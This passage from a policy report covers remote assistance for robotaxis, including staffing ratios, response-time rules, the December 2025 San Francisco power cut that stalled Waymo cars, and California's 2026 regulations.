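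A reviewer of Goodall's paper raised the related objection that supervisors might need shorter shifts and more frequent breaks, because the job requires vigilance and has long quiet periods. That would increase the number of supervisors employed but not the number on duty at any one time. Goodall suggested that research on air traffic controllers might help settle the question.

Schrank and colleagues varied the mental load on people answering vehicles' requests at their remote assistance workplace. Participants rated their situation awareness slightly lower as the load rose, even in routine tasks for which they had trained. Self-ratings may understate the effect, because people cannot report what they failed to notice. The researchers suggested that operators should finish dealing with a vehicle's request before attending to anything else.

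*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares several ways of controlling automated vehicles at roadworks and includes requests that reach one operator at the same time. Simultaneous requests matter because a method that works well for one vehicle might be slow to pause and resume. For instance, an operator sketching a path has to remember the gap and the route, while one choosing from a menu has less to remember. The paper also considers a question from earlier research about how many extra operators are needed for the remaining vehicles when one operator supervising N vehicles has to take over one of them. The answer could be as high as N − 1.

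### Watching, answering and driving

One person can remotely drive one vehicle, watch perhaps five, or answer requests from dozens or more. These limits have different causes, so a company cannot use one to justify another.

Remote driving takes a person's full attention. Better equipment can make it safer, but it cannot let one person drive two cars at once. Germany's ordinance on remote driving therefore allows each driver only one vehicle at a time. A few remote drivers can still serve a large fleet if the cars rarely need driving, because each driver can then help many cars in turn.

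The number of vehicles one person can watch depends on how fast the scenes change and how soon the watcher has to react. It hardly depends on how often the vehicles send help requests, because the watcher is there to catch dangers that don't trigger one. Better automation may make the job harder, because it is difficult to stay alert for rare events. In a larger fleet, watchers can cover for each other during breaks, but each can still watch only a few video feeds at once.

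Assistants who answer requests instead of watching cars are free between requests, so the same team can serve twice as many cars if requests from each car come half as often. The efficiency gains of a large pool apply only to this kind of work, and figures such as 43 cars per agent are plausible only for it. If Waymo's agents had to watch every car in its February fleet, at five cars each, the company would need 600 people on duty instead of 70.

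Some jobs combine these tasks. Suppose an operator watches five cars and also answers their requests. If each car asks once an hour and each answer takes a minute, the operator spends five minutes of every hour looking closely at one car and neglecting the other four. If the operator has to drive one car for ten minutes, somebody else must watch the other four or those cars must stop. The Coventry arrangement, in which the watcher hands over the intervention, avoids this gap but requires a second team.

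### China's ratio of one to three

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow operators of fully autonomous taxis to use remote safety officers, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Operators may do this in designated areas if safety is assured and the city government approves. Taxis with less automation need a safety officer on board, as do buses and, in principle, lorries. Local transport authorities may set stricter requirements.

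The wording is unclear on two points. The ministry takes its classes of automation from a national standard in which "highly" and "fully" autonomous broadly correspond to Levels 4 and 5. On a literal reading, Level 4 taxis, the kind that companies run today, would need somebody on board, and the ratio would not apply to them. The guidelines also do not specify whether the officers who count towards the ratio must all be on duty. If a company could count everyone on its payroll, three eight-hour shifts would leave one officer on duty for every nine cars.

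If all of these officers must be on duty, the ratio requires far more staff per vehicle than Waymo uses. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers. With one request per vehicle-hour and a minute per request, each officer would spend three minutes an hour answering. The ministry evidently wanted them to do more than answer requests, since safety officers must be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies, and operators must monitor their vehicles' area, route and status. For somebody who has to follow the traffic and step in, three vehicles is well below the Coventry figure of five.

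American law has no comparable figure. In 2020, Goodall found that no state with rules on remote operation required one operator per vehicle, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* found in 2024 that no jurisdiction did.

### The case for a fixed ratio

An inspector can check the ratio of vehicles to supervisors by counting cars and people, without access to the company's software. This is an advantage while companies keep their request rates secret. The ratio also does not depend on what a company counts as a request or when it starts timing.

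A low limit on the number of cars per supervisor also guarantees a reserve for bad days. If every car in a fleet asks for help at once and each answer takes a minute, a supervisor with three cars finishes in three minutes, while one with 43 cars needs 43 minutes. Average demand would not justify keeping so many people on duty, but they may prevent waiting cars from blocking a city.

The main objection to a fixed ratio is that, for people who answer requests, it limits the number of vehicles per person rather than the wait for help. The control rooms in the table all have the same number of vehicles per assistant, but their waits differ by far more than any reasonable rule would tolerate. A fixed ratio also gives a company no reward for improving its cars, because it requires as many officers for cars that request help once a month as for cars that request it every ten minutes. Waits also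 depend on whether officers share the fleet. If each officer serves only three particular cars, about one request in thirty comes while the officer is busy with another car, even at one request per vehicle-hour. If 34 officers share 100 cars, a request almost never finds them all busy.

### The case for a maximum response time

A regulator could instead limit how long a vehicle may wait for an answer. This addresses the obstruction directly and lets the company choose its own mix of better software, more staff and fewer cars.

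A limit on waiting time has to specify the share of requests that must meet it, because with random arrivals no finite staff can guarantee that nobody ever waits longer than a minute. Specifying an average wait is not enough either. With 100 cars, three assistants and one request per vehicle-hour, the control room narrowly meets a common call-centre target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. But 8% of requests wait more than a minute, and 2%, or about two cars an hour, wait more than two minutes.

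Suppose assistants must start handling 99% of requests within a minute. If each vehicle averages one request per hour of operation, a fleet of 100 needs four assistants, or one for every 25 vehicles. A fleet of 1,000 needs 21, or one for about every 48. Requiring one assistant for every 25 vehicles would make the larger company employ nearly twice as many as it needs, while requiring only one for every 48 would leave the smaller company with too few to meet the standard.

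Goodall's own standard is stricter. A car should need help when no operator is free no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated. Goodall estimated that rate at 0.0232 per 100,000 hours, based on medical events among airline pilots. The standard makes sense if the vehicle needs help immediately to avoid a crash, but if it can wait safely behind a lorry, meeting the standard would mean paying for more operators to prevent an inconvenience.

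A response-time limit is harder to enforce than a ratio because the regulator needs complete logs and a definition of when timing starts and stops. The first reply from a person is easy to time, but a useless reply would also count. A company might count only the requests that an agent answered and omit those that the car resolved after a long wait. A tight limit on the whole response time could also push agents to answer faster but less accurately. It would be better to limit the wait for an available agent and measure wrong answers separately.

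A cap on the number of vehicles per person makes sense for supervisors who drive or watch, because they cannot pool their attention. Three or five is at least the right order of magnitude for watching. For supervisors who only answer requests for help, a limit on how long vehicles wait seems better, provided that the company must report its slowest responses as well as the average. Even with such a limit, a regulator would learn little about how the company would handle a mass failure until one happened. Before approving a fleet, the regulator could require the company to simulate a third of its cars requesting help within the same minute and to show how long the last one would be stopped in the road.

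## The San Francisco power cut: many cars asking for help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo cars were driving in the area. Some stopped at dark intersections and waited for a remote assistant to confirm that they could cross. So many requests arrived within a short time that the assistants could not keep up.

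### From the first dark signals to the end of service

The number of failed signals is uncertain. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, mentions only "many intersections" in *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025), and eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports only that far more intersections had lost power than Waymo's system usually handles. The often-reported figure of 7,000 comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It is the number of times Waymo's cars crossed a dark signal that day, so it can include the same signal many times.

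Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then goes in turn. Sometimes the car also asks an agent to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate, and waits for the reply. Waymo introduced this step out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and says it worked well in smaller power cuts.

The times below come from Waymo's filing to California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026) and a San Francisco Chronicle report on the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

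| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals start to fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that service continues |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5.46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
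| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and starts to park or recall the fleet |
| 8.24 pm | Mawakana replies that all the locations are clear, and had been since before 7 pm |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Waymo therefore had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, and nearly another hour passed before it stopped the service. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo staff told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the company had delayed because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic and because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The second reason explains why Waymo did not cancel trips in progress, but not why it kept accepting new ones after its own facilities had lost power.

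### How many cars stopped, and whom they blocked

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as "stoppage events", an average of about two per car. The utilities commission uses this term for a stop in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. For example, SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

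Waymo objects that the count includes ordinary delays, such as a congested merge or a wait behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. This is a fair objection to using 1,593 as a count of failures at dark signals. However, Waymo has the logs needed to separate ordinary delays from stops where the car needed help, and it has not published a count that excludes the delays.

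It has not published how long the cars were stopped either. By definition each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the total was at least about 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, a little over 60, somebody had to come and move the car.

Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops. At the commission's conference on 9 January, its representative Jack Stoddard acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles but called further details trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo voluntarily disclosed the figures three weeks later.

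SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFCTA does not say what happened to the ambulance's patient or how much of the delay was spent trying to reach Waymo.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests. The power cut thus overloaded the hotline when the city most needed to report blocked streets. The mayor got through quickly by contacting an executive directly, but ambulance crews do not have that option.

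### Why the requests piled up

A power cut violates the assumption in staffing formulas such as Erlang C that requests for help arrive independently. Every car in the area meets the same problem, and a car that has crossed one intersection without working traffic lights soon reaches another.

The number of agents needed depends heavily on when requests arrive. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the 7,000 crossings had required one minute of an agent's time. Spread evenly over 11 hours, they would have kept about 11 agents busy. If half had fallen within a single hour, that hour would have needed about 58 agents. Waymo reported two months later that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide, who also had to serve every other city.

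Waymo says its cars ask for confirmation only occasionally at dark signals, so the real number of confirmations was probably well below 7,000. The agents still fell behind. The surge may have been sharper than in this example, each answer may have taken longer than a minute, or only some of the agents may have been free and certified for this kind of request. Waymo has not published the figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

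Requests about a dark traffic light also stay in the queue unusually long. McNamara told Senator Markey that the cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers. That is plausible when the obstacle is a lorry that may drive off, but a traffic light without power stays dark, so waiting gives the car little new evidence.

The queue can then grow further, because cars waiting at an intersection add to the congestion and an agent needs longer to understand a crowded scene than an empty one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If an agent answers the car at the back first, that car still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the car ahead has gone. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone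 would. He was speculating about the industry, and Waymo has not confirmed that this happened in San Francisco. But Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier way of setting priorities had been inadequate.

Nobody has established why the surge began around 5 pm, after five hours with few difficulties. The sun had just set, so both the streets and the signals were dark, but Waymo's staff mentioned only how large the power cut was, how long it lasted, and how cautious the cars were at fully dark signals.

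### Whether the confirmation made anyone safer

A confirmation can prevent a serious mistake on an ordinary day. If the car mistakes a working light for a dead one because of low sun, it may stop and then drive out in front of traffic that has a green light. An agent can catch the error by checking the other lights around the intersection.

This check is most useful when dark signals are rare, but agents have to make it most often during a power cut, when it is nearly worthless. Suppose an ADS mistakes a working signal for a dark one once in 100,000 signals, in a city where one signal in 10,000 is dark. About one in eleven of its reports of a dark signal will be wrong, which justifies asking a person. If 90% of the signals in a district are dark, only about one report in a million will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them.

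Waymo's agents also had to judge whether crossing was appropriate, and that judgment could still be useful in a power cut. Police and parking control officers were directing traffic at some intersections, and a person may understand an officer's gestures better than the ADS does. The car's own sensors are better than an agent for judging gaps in traffic, because a gap will have changed by the time the agent's answer arrives.

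Waymo told KQED that its cars had made the 7,000 crossings without incident. This is evidence that the cars drove well, but not that the confirmations helped, because Waymo has not said how many of the crossings an agent approved. It would be more useful to know how often an agent rightly refused permission. Without that figure, the benefit of the confirmations is unknown, and it has to be weighed against an ambulance that lost 40 minutes and two fire crews that were blocked.

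William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. Waymo has moved in this direction and can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars treat dark signals there as expected and send fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Both measures address what went wrong in December. It seems better to require confirmation only at isolated dark signals and at intersections with an officer than to require it everywhere or nowhere.

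### When the connection itself fails

The link between cars and agents probably held during the power cut, since Waymo describes a backlog of requests, not a loss of contact. A longer power cut or an earthquake could also disable the mobile network. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the San Francisco stoppages a failure of operational management and said thousands of robotaxis might block roads after an earthquake.

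The companies' letters to Markey include brief statements of what their vehicles do when they lose contact with remote staff.

| Company | Behaviour without a link or an answer |
|---|---|
| Aurora | If nobody answers, for whatever reason, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | The car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop |
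| Nuro | If every backup connection fails, the vehicle comes to a "safe state" |
| Waymo | The car can go on driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over |
| Zoox | The robotaxi can operate fully without a link, and can pull over by itself |

Nuro's promise is the vaguest, because a standstill in a traffic lane might count as a safe state. Motional's allows the car to stay where it is. Zoox's does not specify whether a robotaxi finishes its trip or only drives far enough to park. None of the letters covers what happens if there is no free space at the kerb, or how the vehicles behave when all of them lose contact at the same time.

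Interiano's wording for Aurora covers a case that the others do not mention, in which the link works but nobody answers. This happened in San Francisco. According to McNamara, a Waymo car that has lost its connection looks for a place to pull over, but a car waiting for a confirmation stayed at the intersection. An overloaded control room may therefore have been worse for traffic than one that was offline. The companies could set a time limit, after which a car would act as though the link had failed. After thirty seconds without an answer, for example, it could turn right or pull over where it can do so safely.

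German law takes the opposite risk by requiring an autonomous vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition when its link to the technical supervisor breaks. The rule protects people from a vehicle that nobody can stop remotely, but a citywide mobile network failure would halt every such vehicle there within moments. If the vehicles could finish a short trip on roads they handle well, fewer would stop in traffic lanes, though nobody could intervene on the way.

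### Why a hundred safe stops can block a city

The minimal risk condition describes the state of one vehicle. A car that stands still with its hazard lights on is unlikely to hit anybody, and other drivers can usually get round it. This reasoning fails when many cars stop near each other. A hundred cars parked in a line take up about 600 metres of kerb, which a city centre rarely has free, so some will stop in a lane. On a street with two lanes in one direction, two cars stopped side by side block all the traffic behind them.

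Emergency vehicles are affected most, because they need every block on their route to be passable. An ambulance driving ten blocks has a 1% chance of meeting an obstruction if one block in a thousand is obstructed, and a 40% chance if one in twenty is. At the higher rate, the detour may be blocked too.

One car's cautious stop can also cause another car to stop. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two of them appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped because it detected them.

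Smith wants to add a minimum standard to the minimal risk condition in J3016. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 because it depends on somebody else to resolve the situation. A stricter definition would stop companies from describing such a pause as a safe fallback. But it would still apply to each car separately, so the combined effect of a hundred stops could be unacceptable even if each stop met the standard. Preventing that would require somebody to plan for the whole fleet.

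It is hard to establish how often such mass stoppages happen. In August 2023, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and Cruise then agreed with California's DMV to halve its fleet. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that immobilised vehicles have become common among operators, yet the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news.

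Companies must now report immobilisations and state whether several of their vehicles were involved at once. But a vehicle counts as immobilised only if a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, so companies would not have to report a fleet that blocked intersections for ten minutes and then drove on. Of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco, the definition would cover at most the 60 or so that ended in a retrieval.

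### Fewer requests or more staff

Letting cars decide more by themselves is the only remedy that becomes more effective as the emergency grows, because each car brings its own computer. However, engineers have to foresee the emergency. Marking a blacked-out region helps cars handle dark traffic signals, but not a fallen power line or a crack across the road. Letting cars decide more also removes a check on errors they don't notice, so a company should be able to show from its logs that the agents' confirmations were rarely needed.

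Reserve staff can deal with problems that nobody foresaw. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the company analyses demand and can add agents to match it. That system was evidently too slow or too small in December. Waymo says it has since improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not tell the hearing how many extra staff it has or when it will expand its capacity. Reserves are expensive if they sit idle, and of little use if they take an hour to reach their desks, because the surge in requests at Waymo led to a suspension within an hour. Employees with other jobs in the company could fill the gap if they stay certified to handle the few types of request that a disaster is likely to produce.

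Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called for the hearing, asked how Waymo could rely on agents in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location had made no difference, and he is probably right. The distance adds a tenth of a second of delay, which doesn't matter to a car that waits for minutes, and a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect the electricity supply of an office on another continent.

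Companies with several centres, such as Waymo and Zoox, can move work between them. Motional has only one centre, in Las Vegas, although it reports redundancy at several layers of its platform. Moving work from a failed centre succeeds as long as the others have enough spare capacity. If four equal centres are each 60% busy and one fails, the other three rise to 80%. If all four are 80% busy when one fails, the other three would need to work at about 107% of their capacity, and the queue would grow. Moving work protects against the loss of a building but adds no capacity when all the centres are busy.

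### Getting cars off the road

Zoox reduces its fleet when its remote staff are too busy, which reduces the number of requests for help. Waymo did the same in San Francisco, but only after the queue had formed. Refusing new trips as soon as waiting times exceed a set limit would help more, while letting passengers already on board finish their journeys.

Even an early recall takes time, because each car has to drive to its depot through the same dark intersections and may send further requests on the way. Waymo's facilities had lost power too, and the Chronicle described a video of "absolute mayhem" outside one depot. Waymo therefore told its cars to park and brought them back in waves. Parking is the better choice while the streets are full, if the cars can find space. In an evacuation, however, withdrawing the fleet could strand people who depend on it, and Smith wants emergency plans to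 cover this.

Roadside crews and tow trucks carried out 62 of the retrievals in December, by Waymo's count. Crews have to travel through congestion that the stranded cars helped cause. If each retrieval takes half an hour, ten crews need about three hours to clear 62 cars. Participants at the hearing also discussed whether Waymo could pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to assist stalled cars. These workers might arrive sooner because many are already on the streets, but they would need training and secure access to drive one away.

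Emergency services are often at the scene first, and they moved two Waymo cars by hand during the power cut. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, said that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car remotely, but they cannot always get through, and sometimes the remote staff cannot move the car. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, complained that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed that the city relies too much on first responders for this work.

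Manual access is still worth having as a last resort, because a fire crew blocked by a car needs a way to move it without a phone call. A 2024 state law requires companies to let emergency officials move a vehicle or have it moved, and limits how long officials can be kept waiting on the phone. The police officer in Austin who drove a Waymo car into a garage needed about a minute and a half once he reached it. That is acceptable for a single car, but too slow if there is one at every intersection. He could use the steering wheel, but Zoox's robotaxi has none, so a crew blocked by one depends on remote staff, a tow truck or enough people to push it.

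## Rules in California, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Switzerland

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules for automated vehicles. They set separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, and limit how long a company may take to answer a call from the emergency services. The California Department of Motor Vehicles describes them as the most comprehensive in the United States in its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The European Union, Britain and Japan each define a single role instead, and leave more of the detail to companies, national law or later regulations.

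The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the state's requirements for staff. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial service, which the state calls deployment.

### From one remote operator to two roles

California's first rules for driverless vehicles recognised only a "remote operator". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) says this could be a person outside the driver's seat who could perform the dynamic driving task or cause the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition. The definition did not cover someone who could only give the vehicle information, such as that the lorry ahead had parked.

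The new rules divide the role in two:

- A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback when the automation fails, in real time. This includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.
- A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, or alerts the ADS that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. An assistant can also give the vehicle new goals or tasks, but does not drive it.

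The California DMV had started to align its terms with J3016 in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The industry still objected that the two roles did not match industry standards, and the DMV amended both definitions, as it explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

It remains unclear whether an employee who watches the traffic on a screen, ready to intervene, is a remote driver or an assistant. The regulation counts monitoring the driving environment as part of the dynamic driving task, so the employee arguably performs part of that task and is a remote driver. This would match the British Law Commission's view. A company could argue that the employee is an assistant because the ADS also monitors the road and the definition of an assistant includes alerting the ADS to the need to stop.

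Both definitions also treat a person as "remote" if they are merely outside the driver's seat. An employee in the front passenger seat who can brake the car could therefore count as a remote driver, despite feeling the car's movements and needing no wireless link.

A car driven from a control room also fits neither of the regulation's two modes of operation. A vehicle is in autonomous mode while the ADS performs the driving task, and in conventional mode while a driver in the driver's seat controls it. The earlier definition of autonomous mode, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, included technology outside the vehicle, but it too referred to hardware and software performing the task.

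This gap matters because several duties apply only in autonomous mode. Companies must report the miles their vehicles drive in that mode, and the vehicles must store sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision in that mode. Read literally, neither duty covers a car under remote control, such as the Tesla that hit a construction barricade in Austin. The company would still have to send California the crash report that it files with NHTSA. California requires that report even if the federal government stops requiring it.

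### Licences, training and location

The state asks far more of remote drivers than of remote assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | One for each named person | None |
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle, and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no blame for a crash with injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
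| Training | Course and assessment, then a certificate for each type of task | Course and assessment, then a certificate for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company describes how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
| Heavy lorries | Federal standards for commercial drivers, limits on hours, drug and alcohol tests | No further qualification |

The difference makes sense for the driving record, since only the remote driver drives. It is harder to justify for fatigue, because a tired assistant can misread a scene and let a car proceed into danger.

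Training for both roles must cover the ADS, the tools and the procedure for passing a difficult case to somebody else. The company must assess whether each person is ready for the specific type of task or request, and keep a current list of who holds which certificate. If it changes the course substantially, it must send the DMV the new outline within ten business days. The rules set no minimum hours, pass mark or interval for repeating the test. Waymo told Senator Markey that it tests its agents every six months, which is more than the state requires.

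Neither role has to be performed in a particular place. An assistant needs "a valid driver's license", but the regulation does not specify which state or country must have issued it. The company must record the issuing jurisdiction, so the DMV evidently expected licences from more than one. Waymo's agents in the Philippines therefore appear to qualify with Philippine licences. From July 2028, the state law that Legal 500 describes will regulate where remote drivers work.

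The regulation does not limit the number of vehicles per supervisor either. A company must describe to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants should be available at any time. This suits a large pool of staff answering occasional questions. But the rules set no maximum wait for a vehicle, so a company can comply even if the process it describes leaves cars stopped at a junction.

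If a road closes and assistants or drivers for heavy lorries choose another route, they may not rely only on ordinary mapping programs such as Google Maps, because these do not show where a lorry of a given size may legally go. They may use such a route only if safety requires the lorry to keep moving, not to make a delivery on time.

### The power to stop a vehicle

Under the new rules, every remote assistant and remote driver must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. The vehicle must then stay there without performing any function in autonomous mode.

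This is a stronger power than German law gives the technical supervisor. In Germany, a car ordered to deactivate can still look for the safest place to stop. Under California's rule, an assistant who sees a child ahead can stop the car without waiting for it to choose where to stop. Waymo did not mention such a command in its February letter to Senator Markey, but it needs one to comply in California.

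In the Cruise collision, a stop command would have come too late to prevent the second movement. An assistant who had realised that the woman was under the car could still have stopped it and kept the ADS from moving it again. The regulation does not require the car to stay still after a collision until someone has looked at the scene.

California sets no time limit for a command to stop to take effect, and it imposes no general duty to watch for dangers. An assistant can stop a car but will therefore usually be looking at it only because it has requested help. A car stopped in its current path can also block a lane or be hit by another driver. The assistant has to weigh these risks against the danger ahead, perhaps in less than a second.

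The sections on remote staff contain no equivalent of the German duty to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. Companies must separately certify that the ADS is designed to obey traffic law in its operating area, except where safety requires otherwise. Because this certification covers the system's design, it gives little protection against a wrong answer from a remote assistant, like the one given in Austin.

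### The link and its delay

Every driverless vehicle needs a communication link to request and receive remote support and to report its location and status. A vehicle that carries passengers also needs a way for them to talk to the staff. The company must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and the link, using a redundant network. It must also describe what the vehicle does if the link fails or deteriorates. The monitoring can be automatic and doesn't require anyone to watch the road.

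Applicants must also send the DMV photographs of the screens, keyboards, joysticks or steering wheels that their staff use. The photographs don't show whether staff use this equipment to drive or only to advise.

California requires the company to state the average and maximum latency in its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company must also describe how it tested that its operations remain reliable with those delays. California sets no limit on latency like the 0.2 seconds in Germany's ordinance on remote driving. The safety case also covers what triggers a request for assistance, how long responses take, what data the assistant receives and how the data help the assistant understand the scene.

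The DMV will therefore receive several of the figures that the companies withheld from Senator Markey, including the worst-case latency. The public may not see them, because companies can redact what they consider confidential business information if they justify the redaction. Earlier rules did not require a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, some commenters objected that California's definition of a safety case was broader than the industry's usual one, but the DMV rejected the objection.

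A maximum latency stated in a safety case is more useful than a single legal limit if the DMV considers it alongside the vehicle's speed and the supervisor's task. A half-second delay is tolerable when a supervisor is answering a question about a parked lorry, but alarming when the supervisor is steering at 30 mph. The advantage of a fixed limit is that an inspector can check it on the road. The usefulness of a safety case depends largely on how well the department's staff, or the outside experts it may consult, understand the evidence.

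### Thirty seconds for the emergency services

Since 1 July 2026, companies with vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) have had to certify that they answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a two-way voice device that lets an official near the vehicle talk to staff. Heavy lorries need a telephone line with the same time limit. The rules implement a 2024 California law, AB 1777, which grew out of complaints by San Francisco's public safety officials.

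The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, a phrase the regulation doesn't define. If it means understanding the vehicle's situation, a person who answers the phone without having seen the scene does not yet comply. Gaining that understanding took at least about 29 seconds in the trials that Mutzenich and colleagues cited. If the phrase means having access to the vehicle's cameras and location, the requirement is easy to meet but much less useful to a fire crew.

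The company must also have staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These staff don't have to answer the phone themselves, so a call centre employee could pick up within 30 seconds and then transfer the fire captain to an assistant. No rule limits the time until the car moves.

The new limit addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during San Francisco's power cut, but it makes no exception for a sudden surge in calls. The regulation doesn't require companies to report how quickly they answer, so the DMV will probably learn of a breach only when an emergency service complains or the department asks for the records.

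Officials can also send a geofencing message, which tells a company to keep its vehicles out of a particular area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The California DMV announcement goes further, stating that vehicles inside must leave and no others may enter, but the regulation sets a time limit only for the company's instruction. According to the California DMV explanation of the final text, the DMV narrowed the definition after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the 2024 law. The narrower duty is realistic, since a car surrounded by stationary traffic cannot leave in two minutes, but a fire chief cannot assume that the street will be clear by then.

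During a police stop or inspection, remote staff must follow the officer's commands and may not make the vehicle move unless an officer directs them to. If the vehicle has a manual override, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them.

### Reports on failures and stranded vehicles

Companies that tested in California used to file yearly reports of disengagements, occasions when a test driver or the system switched off the automation. The DMV has abolished these reports, saying that they included precautionary and routine interventions and provided no meaningful insight into safety. Instead, companies that test with a driver on board must file monthly reports of occasions when the driver took over because a failure kept the ADS from reliably performing its part of the driving task.

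The old disengagement figures were misleading because cautious test drivers made a company look worse and easy roads made it look better. The new report has a different weakness, because a company must first decide whether a failure occurred. If an ADS misreads a line and a test driver corrects the steering, the company could classify this as a malfunction or as a cautious intervention by the driver. Disengagement reports covered both, but the new report includes only malfunctions.

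The new reports contain little about vehicles without a driver. The monthly reports cover takeovers by test drivers, and in commercial service the equivalent reports are required only for Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must be ready to drive. For robotaxis, the main reports besides those on crashes and mileage cover immobilisations, which are stops in a traffic lane after which someone had to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely.

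For each immobilisation, the company must report:

- the time and place, the speed limit and how many minutes the vehicle stood still
- what the ADS or a remote assistant tried before somebody moved the vehicle
- who or what finally moved it
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on railway tracks
- whether other vehicles from the same company were stuck in a lane within 50 metres at the same time.

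These details could show how well remote assistance works when a car is in serious trouble. A record of a 25-minute stop and three failed attempts by an assistant would be far more informative than a count of stops. The 50-metre limit is too short for identifying a citywide failure, because cars stranded at neighbouring junctions are often further apart than that. The DMV can still identify one by comparing times and coordinates, except for privately owned vehicles, whose manufacturers may omit both.

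The listed ways to move a vehicle include a command from a remote assistant, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of an immobilisation. If a car stands in a lane for ten minutes before an assistant gets it moving, one company might report the stop and another might leave it out. None of the reports covers how often vehicles request assistance, how long they wait for an answer, or how often the answer is wrong.

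### What changed and when

| Subject | Earlier rule | New rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | One role, the remote operator | Separate requirements for drivers and assistants | 28 April 2026 |
| Sanctions | Suspend or revoke the permit | Also restrict fleet size, area or hours, or require a person on board | 28 April 2026 |
| Emergency calls | A plan for interaction with the police | An answer within 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
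| Traffic violations | No notice to the company | Notice of noncompliance | 1 July 2026 |
| Problems during testing | Yearly disengagement reports | Monthly reports on failures and immobilisations | 120 days after the rules took effect, about 26 August 2026 |
| Problems in commercial service | No disengagement reports | Quarterly reports on immobilisations | First full quarter, July to September 2026 |

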